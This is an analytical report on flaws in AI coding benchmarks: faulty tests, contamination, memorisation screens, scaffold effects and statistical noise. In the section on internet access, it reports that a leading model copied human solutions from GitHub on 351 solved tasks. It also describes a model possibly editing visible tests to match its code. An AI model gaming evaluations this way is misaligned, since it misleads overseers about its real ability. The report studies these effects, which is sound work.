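Two audits in 2026 suggested that many of the failures models had on SWE-Bench Pro were not genuine. When Pro came out in 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 23% on it, although most top models scored above 70% on Verified. On its research site, Scale Labs, Scale AI presented the drop as a sign that Pro was harder and more realistic. Pro's makers had also paid people to write fuller descriptions and remove unsuitable tests, which gave some reason to think that the failures were genuine.

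Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, published its audit in May. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for about 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. On Pro, its verdict differed from the test result in about a third of attempts. By its judgment, the tests rejected correct work in 24% of all attempts and accepted wrong work in 8.5%. On DeepSWE, the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

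One of the rejected patches failed for much the same reason as in pylint-4551. The gold patch had reorganised a small internal function. The model wrote the same logic directly where the program needed it, but its patch failed because the tests imported a name that existed only in the gold patch.

One reason for caution about these results is that Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's. It also relied on a language model as judge, which can make mistakes. The 900 attempts cover only 30 tasks, and one faulty test can spoil all 30 attempts at its task, so including a few faulty tasks by chance would change the result considerably. Datacurve did publish the DeepSWE tasks and the records of the models' attempts, so others can check them.

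OpenAI's audit, published in July, covered all 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews.

In one review, AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each flagged task. They could search the repository, run the tests and study how models had failed. Access to the code matters because a description that looks vague on its own may be clear to someone who knows the project's conventions. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken.

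In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis or the models' attempts, which reduced the risk that they would simply accept the filter's conclusions. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

The engineers were stricter than the agents and more likely to find several faults in the same task. When the agents named a type of fault, the engineers agreed in 74% of cases. The largest disagreement was over low-coverage tests, which were the engineers' most common finding in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks but the agents' in only 4.1%. OpenAI concluded that the agents had been conservative. It added that "not broken" was never the most common human label for a flagged task. That claim is hard to reconcile with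 a count of 249 out of 286, unless the count also depended on the fault's severity.

Some faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both counts leave out any faults it missed. Those faults are most likely to be weak tests, because a successful attempt gives less sign of a problem than a failed one.

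OpenAI had a stake in the outcome too. In a ranking of coding agents by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, its GPT-5.5 model had scored 31 points on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. But a third group reached a similar result while choosing tasks for a benchmark on writing tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of existing tests from 0 to 100, and people then reviewed the outcome. With a pass mark of 80, it kept 461 of Pro's 731 tasks, 278 of the 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 of the 113 in DeepSWE. It therefore rejected 37% of Pro, slightly more than OpenAI's engineers did, but only 7% of Multilingual and 3% of DeepSWE. The pass mark is a matter of choice, but it was the same for all three benchmarks. These rates also support Datacurve's claim that its own tests are more reliable.

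Scale AI and the SWE-bench researchers do not appear to have published replies to the 2026 audits. Deng and colleagues had already removed some of Pro's tests in February, before either audit of Pro. Some of the removed tests had never been meant for the benchmark. Others were out of date, including tests that required the year to be 2025 and so would reject every solution from 1 January 2026.

### How grading errors change a score

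A simple formula shows what these faults do to a model's score. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the model truly solves, *r* the share of its correct solutions that the tests reject, and *a* the share of its wrong solutions that the tests accept. Then:

observed score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The first term of the sum is correct work that passes, and the second is wrong work that passes. If *r* and *a* are the same for every model, the score cannot fall below *a* or rise above 1 − *r*.

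As VentureBeat words Datacurve's results, the tests rejected correct implementations 24% of the time (*r*) and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time (*a*). At those rates, a model that truly solved 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, and one that solved 90% would score about 69%. The errors raise the scores of models that truly solve less than about 26% of the tasks and lower the scores of those that solve more. They also shrink differences, so a real improvement of ten points appears as less than seven.

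Datacurve's figures of 24% and 8.5% must be shares of all attempts, unless someone got the total by mistakenly adding rates for two different groups. They add up to 32.5%, which matches its main result that about a third of verdicts were wrong. If 24% of correct solutions and 8.5% of wrong ones had received the wrong verdict, the overall error rate would lie between those two numbers.

For shares of all attempts, the calculation is different. The tests failed 24 correct attempts in every 100 and passed 8.5 wrong ones, so the observed score was 15.5 points below the true one, averaged over the models in the sample. The rates *r* and *a* also depend on how many attempts passed. Suppose that half of them did:

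| Per 100 attempts | Tests pass it | Tests fail it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | 41.5 | 24 | 65.5 |
| Work is wrong | 8.5 | 26 | 34.5 |
| **Total** | **50** | **50** | **100** |

In this example, the models actually solved 65.5% of the tasks. For every 100 solutions, the tests rejected 24 of the 65.5 correct ones, so *r* is about 37%, and accepted 8.5 of the 34.5 wrong ones, so *a* is about 25%. Both rates are much higher than 24% and 8.5%, which are shares of all solutions. On DeepSWE, the same subtraction changes the average score by less than one point.

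Both readings conflict with the top score of 80.3% that OpenAI reports on Pro. If *r* were 24% for every model, none could score above 76%. If the figures are shares of all attempts, at most 91.5% of the attempts can have been correct, so *r* is at least 26% and the limit falls to about 74%.

Datacurve's 30 tasks may have been worse than average, or its judge may have been too lenient on failed patches. But OpenAI's own audit suggests another explanation. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 587 passes. The agent-assisted review left only 531 sound tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these had weak tests, which are easy to pass. But even if the model passed every sound task and every task whose main fault was a weak test, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks (36 by the engineers' count) whose faults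 should have made them harder to pass.

So models can sometimes pass a broken task, and *r* varies between models. On a task like pylint-4551, a model passes if it happens to name its function `get_annotation`. It might guess the name from the project's other code, remember it from training, or find the original fix in files left in the test environment. Any of these lowers *r* for that model and raises its score, even if its engineering is no better. This may explain part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro, but it is impossible to tell how much from the score alone.

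Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total score. On Verified, stronger tests lowered the leading system's score by 16.6 points, while the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty could have lowered a model's score by up to 16.4 points. A system affected by both the weak tests and the faulty tasks could get nearly the right score even though many of its individual grades were wrong. That score is little help to someone who wants to know which kinds of task a model can do, or who needs to know whether the score is too high or too low before comparing it with a safety threshold.

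The error rates differ between models, so no single adjustment can correct every published score. Regrading a model on only the sound tasks would be better, but that requires a list of them. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published the findings of its two 2026 audits without the labels for individual tasks. He wants leaderboard publishers to release audit results with their leaderboards, list the unstated details that the tests require, and give a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks.

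## Checking whether a model has already seen the answers

Even with perfect tests, a score cannot show whether a model worked out a fix or remembered it. The tasks come from public projects whose repaired code has been online for years, and AI developers train their models on a lot of public code.

A model can get an answer in three ways. It may have seen the answer in training, in the project's later code, its release notes or a copy of the benchmark. The issue may contain the solution, since people who report bugs often suggest how to fix them. Aleithan and colleagues found solutions in the issues for a third of the GPT-4 patches they examined. The model may also find the answer while it works, in something it can access. Anyone can check the issues for solutions by reading them, but exposure in training is much harder to establish because developers keep their training data private.

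The SWE-bench paper gave researchers some early, though limited, evidence that models weren't remembering fixes. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), it argued that a task's difficulty didn't depend on the date of its fix. If models were remembering fixes, tasks with older fixes should have been easier, because those fixes had more time to enter the training data. But the best model in the SWE-bench paper solved only about 2% of the tasks, which left few successes to compare. The argument also doesn't help with a model whose training data extends past the date of every task.

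### OpenAI's probe of three models

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled such a parameter from about version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django and predicted that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. OpenAI traced this information to Django's release notes. The model could therefore have learned about the parameter from a later version's documentation without seeing anything from SWE-bench.

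In February 2026 OpenAI published a broader test, in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out information about the task from the other model. It could change its hints and instructions after each reply, and could also write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the reply revealed about the task that GPT-5 hadn't supplied, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strong cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

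In the clearest published example, GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of django-11099, the task about usernames that end in a line break. Gemini got the title slightly wrong but reproduced both corrected lines of the gold patch, with the right file and line numbers.

GPT-5.2-Chat received a task ID and part of a sentence saying that a Django login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model named the file and function and wrote the exact condition from the gold patch. That condition also covers a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.

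When GPT-5 asked Claude Opus 4.5 about Astropy, an astronomy library, Opus 4.5 named the file and the function, and quoted a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the repository before the fix, where any model attempting the task can read them. GPT-5's question had also revealed that the pull request changed the code under the comment. The example therefore mainly shows that Opus 4.5 knew Astropy's source code very well, and is weaker evidence that it knew the solution.

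OpenAI ran the same test on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

These results show that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. They do not show how much contamination raises scores, and OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall. A model that can recite a fix when questioned may not use that memory during the benchmark, and the memory does not raise its score on tasks it could have solved anyway. The probe can also miss exposure that helps a model. OpenAI compares a contaminated model to a student who has seen the exam beforehand and will do better even without memorising the answers. The results also do not rank the three models, since OpenAI left out reasoning models and acknowledged that the three probably differ in ability.

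### Scores above 83.6%

OpenAI's audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified offers an indirect way to check whether having seen the answers raised a model's total score. The audit found 82 of the tasks (59.4%) faulty. A model that failed all 82 could pass at most 418 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 83.6%, so a model with a higher score must have passed at least one faulty task.

Two Claude models have since scored well above this. In their system cards, Anthropic reports averages over five trials of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 88.6% for the later Claude Opus 4.8, or about 469 and 443 tasks. Even if each model solved all 418 of the other tasks, Mythos Preview must have passed an average of at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones per trial, and Opus 4.8 at least 25.

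One explanation is memory of the original fix, which OpenAI favours and the `edit_only` case supports.

A model could also guess the name correctly. In pylint-4551, the file that needs the unmentioned `get_annotation` function also contains `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming habits might well choose the required name. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might think of creating such a function. Better models should be better at this kind of guessing, which is a real skill, although engineers wouldn't normally need to guess the name a colleague chose.

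The audit may also have been too harsh. Human reviewers judged which tasks were "extremely difficult or impossible", and they could have underestimated how much a careful reader can infer from the surrounding code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks. OpenAI read that as a sign of contamination, but some of the 31 may have been fair. OpenAI published GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of them.

All three explanations are probably true of some tasks, but the totals alone cannot give the proportions.

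### Familiar projects and remembered fixes

Researchers outside the companies have tried to measure how much models have memorized by comparing tasks that a model may have seen with similar tasks that it probably hasn't. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. The projects in Verified contain an average of 764 Python files. OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified, with 76% correct. On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas, no model got more than 53%.

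In a second experiment, the researchers deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the real code. The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks and 18% on other benchmarks.

Both gaps suggest that models know SWE-bench's projects unusually well, which is not quite the same as knowing the answers. A programmer who has worked on Django for years could also name the right file from a bug report without cheating. This familiarity still affects what the score means because, as Epoch AI points out, the benchmark draws on a small set of well-known repositories, and success there may not carry over to a company's private code.

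*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes another test for memorisation, which gives a model the same task in several separate sessions and compares the solutions. They should vary a little if the model reasons its way to a fix each time, and be identical if it has memorised one. The test seems more useful for long patches than for short ones. The repair in django-11099, for example, replaces one symbol in each of two lines, so most competent programmers would write nearly the same thing without having seen it.

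### The Schrödinger experiment

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the code in SWE-bench Verified and measured how much worse the models did. This is the most thorough attempt to separate familiarity with the code from skill.

In an initial recall test, human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and judged whether its replies contained details it hadn't been given. For every model, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% the model recalled part of the patch or the tests. The second figure is a better guide to how often models know the actual answer, because the first includes tasks where the model recalled only the affected file or function, which it could sometimes have guessed.

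For the main experiment, the researchers changed each task in four ways:

1. A language model reworded the issue, and a second model and then an engineer checked that the meaning was the same.
2. A program renamed the project's own files, functions and classes consistently. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The program translated the model's commands back into the real names, so the code itself still ran normally.
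3. Another program changed the order of functions and classes within the files that the gold patch affects.
4. An AI agent rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same, with the bug still in it.

For the last two changes, the researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked. Reviewers also compared 100 random examples of each kind of change with the originals. The models worked in a simple scaffold called mini-swe-agent, with a limit of 250 actions per task. Each result for the disguised code is an average over three differently disguised versions.

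| Model | Original | Renamed only | All four changes | Average actions, original → all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

The scores fell by 6 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, Gemini's, comes from only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so it isn't comparable with the others.

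The new names caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issue did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. Rewriting the code near the bug lowered scores by between 1.2 and 2.8 points. A patch recited line by line would no longer fit the rewritten code, so this small drop suggests that exact recall of patches explains little of these models' scores. The new names mostly made it harder for the models to navigate the code. For the two models whose behaviour the researchers broke down, more than 80% of the extra actions were spent searching and reading the code or running small experiments. On one Django task, the number of actions rose from 37 to 217, but the model submitted the same patch.

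New names might also make the code harder to read, even for a model that had never seen it. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, and needed only 8% more actions when they were disguised. The researchers concluded that the changes remove familiarity without making the tasks harder.

This result is encouraging, but the test was small. It involved one model, which solved 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. A drop of the same proportion here would be four or five tasks, which is small enough for chance to mask. The control also cannot separate knowing Django from knowing the fix to a particular Django bug, because a model has less of both kinds of knowledge about a new task, and a disguise would therefore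 matter less in either case.

The disguise may also fail to detect some memorization, because it leaves the logic of the repair unchanged. A model that remembers the idea of a fix can apply it under the new names. Anthropic used a stricter alteration on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It had found most of the question-and-answer pairs in the training data for Mythos Preview, so it altered 100 items in ways that changed the correct answer. Mythos Preview and two rival models did better on the altered items than on the originals, which suggests that even widespread exposure had helped them little. Doing the same for a software task would require inventing a new bug and writing new tests for it.

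It's also unclear how far the results apply to the strongest systems. GPT-5.1 scored 44.6% here on the original code, but Anthropic lists it at 76.3% in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, so the simple setup evidently lowered its score. DeepSeek explored more than the GPT models, and its score dropped less when the code was disguised. A better scaffold might reduce the drop further.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on 144 questions about three other projects. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, while DeepSeek's barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42. The new names again had the largest effect.

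### Keeping the answers out of training

Developers also try to remove benchmark material before training. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic described three filters. The first removed any document that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The second dropped documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. The third looked for canary strings, unusual strings of characters that benchmark makers add to their files so that developers can recognise and exclude them. Staff then searched the training data by hand for fragments the filters had missed.

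Anthropic admitted that some test material still got into the training data. On one question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 made a mistake and arrived at the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237. That number could not have come from the working, so the model had probably memorised it. Anthropic later found reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the data.

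Repository-issue benchmarks are probably even harder to filter. A fuzzy filter flags documents that resemble a test, but a repaired source file looks like any other source file. Every later version of Django contains the fix for django-11099, so a model developer who wanted to exclude it would have to discard all those versions and every page that discusses the change. Few companies would leave current software out of a coding model's training data to protect a benchmark.

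Tasks that appeared after a model was trained avoid this problem, so SWE-bench-Live and similar sets keep adding recent issues. But an issue added this month may be in the next model's training data. Low scores on new tasks also don't prove that high scores on old ones came from memory. In the Schrödinger experiment, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the new tasks, but the new tasks may have been harder. Chen and colleagues also object that sets of recent issues are small and cover too few kinds of issue.

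New problems are easier to find in mathematics. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Anthropic had collected almost all of Opus 4.8's training data. Anthropic tested the model on those problems and said it was confident that there had been no contamination.

Private tasks can stay useful for longer, and OpenAI now recommends them. Tasks written from scratch, such as those in DeepSWE, keep some protection against contamination even when published. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) follows this approach, with tasks written by specialists in codebases they know and marking schemes that give partial credit. But its makers chose the released tasks for their difficulty against current models, so a low score on them is weak evidence about contamination. A fully private set avoids exposure more reliably, but outsiders can't audit it.

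### Anthropic's memorisation screen

If a model has already seen the answers, a developer can still look for signs of copying in its solutions. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. A Claude model compared each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution was memorised. It looked for distinctive comments and for exact copies of code that a programmer could have written in other ways. Anthropic told it to disregard similarities that any competent solution would have. A simpler program separately flagged patches whose comments closely matched those in the gold patch.

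Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and the older Claude models used for comparison. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic treated the task as suspect for every model. It then recalculated the scores without the suspect tasks, using cut-offs across the whole range of probabilities. The reference cut-off of 0.7 removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each benchmark. Mythos Preview's original lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. These leads shrank by at most 3.5 points, so each was still at least 6 points.

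Anthropic found signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced the patch's helper functions exactly. Anthropic also noted that adding the suspect tasks back lowered the older models' scores but left Mythos Preview's about the same, so it may have memorised some difficult fixes that the older models couldn't work out. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, partly because Mythos Preview had also improved on internal tests that were not in any training data.

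The evidence for that conclusion about the gap between two models is fairly good, but it is less informative about whether 93.9% is the right score. The screen can catch copied text, but not a model that remembers which file to open or what behaviour the tests expect and writes its own code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks on reorganising code, has a similar screen. It reports too little overlap with the gold patches to suggest word-for-word copying, but notes that this does not rule out contamination.

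*Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a personal blog post, also criticizes Anthropic's reporting. It quotes a footnote from the launch of Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic said that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when the suspect tasks were excluded. The post objects that the headline score of 64.3% still included those tasks and that Anthropic had not identified them. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic referred readers to its earlier screen of Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.8 card describes Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", although that screen had found signs of memorization on Pro.

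A list of the suspect tasks would help explain the scores above 83.6%. On Verified, 8% to 15% is 40 to 75 tasks, and Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the tasks that OpenAI considered faulty. If the suspect tasks and the faulty tasks it passed are largely the same, memory is the most likely explanation. If they hardly overlap, Mythos Preview passed faulty tasks without obvious copying, which would suggest that it guessed well or that the audit was too harsh. OpenAI hasn't released its labels for individual tasks, and Anthropic's card doesn't list the tasks it flagged, so outsiders can't compare them.

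## Running the benchmark and reporting a comparable score

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports two scores on SWE-bench Verified. The main one, 80.84%, is an average over 25 trials. The other, 81.4%, came from a modified prompt that told the model to use its tools "ideally more than 100 times", write its own tests before attempting a fix, look for the root cause of the issue and cover every edge case.

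Testers make many choices when they run a benchmark, including which prompt to use. Some change the score by less than a point and others by more than ten, so two published scores are comparable only if the testers made similar choices.

### Scaffolds

The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, can matter far more than the prompt. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on Verified in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, 63.2% in the fuller SWE-agent, and 63.7% in Anthropic's scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points when it moved from SWE-agent to a scaffold by its developer, xAI. Both works gathered figures from several sources, so other settings may have differed too.

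More controlled tests have found smaller effects from the scaffold, at least for strong models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models in three scaffolds on the 642 tasks of a repaired version of Pro. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could not have raised their scores much. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

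A developer's own scaffold doesn't always produce the best score. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested models on 53 tasks involving the software that runs AI models for users. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The larger difference is only three tasks.

### Independent re-runs

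Two organisations run the models themselves, with one setup for all of them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tests models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, a scaffold that works only through the command line. Every task gets 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and up to 100 minutes. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with those that developers reported, and with its own runs of OpenAI's models in Codex:

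| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not reported | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not reported | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but loses by 6.2 points in the uniform setup. A shared scaffold may still suit some models better than others, and OpenAI's models do worse with a bare command line. Someone who plans to use GPT-5.4 in Codex would learn more from the Codex score.

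Even in Codex, CAIS measured GPT-5.4 three points below OpenAI's figure. The difference could be due to chance, hardware, or the precautions CAIS took against cheating.

Epoch AI gives models a command line and two file-editing tools when it runs SWE-bench Verified, and after each turn it tells the model how many tokens are left. It also instructs the model not to change the tests. Without this instruction, a model might rename a function and update the visible tests to match, and its work would then fail the hidden tests.

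On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits, then ran the key models again. Their scores improved significantly, although the models hadn't changed. Epoch AI's main chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade, since a trend line across both versions would make gains from the new setup look like progress in AI.

### Effort and repeated attempts

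Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on Verified at the highest of four effort levels. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic also reported lower levels, and the score rose from 55.1% at low effort to 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at the maximum. More effort can also lower the score. On MCP-Atlas, another benchmark in the same card, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at the maximum.

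The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 solved an average of 17.9% of the tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench per attempt, but solved 32.7% at least once in six attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar gap for Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral. Its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified was 63.5% and its pass@5 was 76.2%, but it solved only 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts.

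Pass@k overstates what a user would get, because only someone with the hidden tests can tell which attempt succeeded. A developer can get part of the gain fairly by running several attempts in parallel and having a program choose which to submit, for example by checking which patches pass the project's existing tests. With five attempts per task, Devstral 2 would score 76.2% if the program always chose a successful attempt when there was one, and 63.5% if it chose at random. A score reported with parallel attempts, but without their number or the selection method, could therefore include an undisclosed gain of up to 12.7 points.

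### Memory, time and internet access

When a model runs programs during the test, its score also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommendations to no limit. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the unlimited one.

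Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not reliably change, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. With more resources than that, the model began to solve tasks in new ways. On a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing several large Python libraries. Under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that writes the calculation from scratch can succeed.

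The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. With five times the memory, the score on 227 tasks rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but did not measure this.

Time limits can lower a slow model's score. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks but had already written a passing patch for 65 of those 78, so the limit caused at most 13 failures, or about 2 percentage points of its score.

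Internet access can matter much more. While repairing Pro, the same researchers found that a leading model had copied the human solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. CAIS blocks GitHub and hides the project's later history, while Epoch AI removes that history and cuts off the network.

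### Missing tasks

Some tasks don't run on every tester's computers. Epoch AI uses 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and, according to Epoch AI, for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but all 500 for later models.

Excluding a few tasks usually has little effect on a score, but it can change a close ranking. GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench developers' own leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 63.7% in Anthropic's scaffold is a share of 489 tasks, counting the 11 missing tasks as failures would lower it to 62.3%, below the 63.2% that the same model scored in SWE-agent. Counting them as successes would raise it to 64.5%.

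### Chance in each run

The same model in the same setup scores differently from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings on Verified ten times each. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

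Small differences early in an attempt can decide the result. Two runs of one model on a Django task began with the same 93 tokens, after which the model wrote "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run it looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

This happened at a temperature of 0, which should remove chance from the choice of each token, but small differences in how computers carry out the calculations still introduce some randomness. Lowering the temperature can also change the ability the test is meant to measure, and one of the models fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers to leave the temperature alone and average over repeated runs.

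Averaging over n runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of n. If Opus 4.6 varies as much as the median combination did, run-to-run variation gives its average over 25 trials a standard error of about 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3 points. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials behind the 81.4%. If it was also 25, the difference between the two prompts has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the gain of 0.56 points could easily be due to chance. If Opus 4.6 varies only as much as the least variable combination in the study, the gain is probably real.

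### Chance in the choice of tasks

Repeating the test can't remove a second source of error. The 500 tasks are a sample of all the repairs that the benchmark's makers might have chosen, and another 500 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For a share p of n independent tasks, Miller gives this formula:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.808 × 0.192 / 500) ≈ 0.018

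The standard error is about 1.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points (1.96 standard errors) in each direction. For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from roughly 77% to 84%.

For a single run, the formula covers both kinds of chance. With K runs, the square of the standard error is:

(variation between tasks + variation between runs ÷ K) / *n*

The first term arises because a model is more likely to solve some tasks than others, and it doesn't depend on K. When K is 1, the two terms add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the choice of tasks can contribute at most 1.8 points to the standard error for Opus 4.6, and probably contributes a little less. For Devstral 2, a single run has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Its scores varied by 1.1 points between runs, so even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the error to about 1.9 points.

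Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people who care only about these 500 tasks can ignore this part of the error. But most readers take the score as evidence of a more general ability.

The true uncertainty may be larger, because the formula assumes that the tasks are independent. They come from only 12 projects, and a model's results within one project tend to be similar. Miller recommends adjusting the standard error for related questions, which tripled it on one reading test. The interval also doesn't account for faulty tests or contamination, because these can push a score consistently in one direction.

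### Comparing models on the same tasks

Anthropic's table for the February 2026 release gives 80.8% for Opus 4.6, 80.9% for Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. If each model had faced a different set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, and the 95% interval would be about ±5 points, too wide for any of these differences to be clear.

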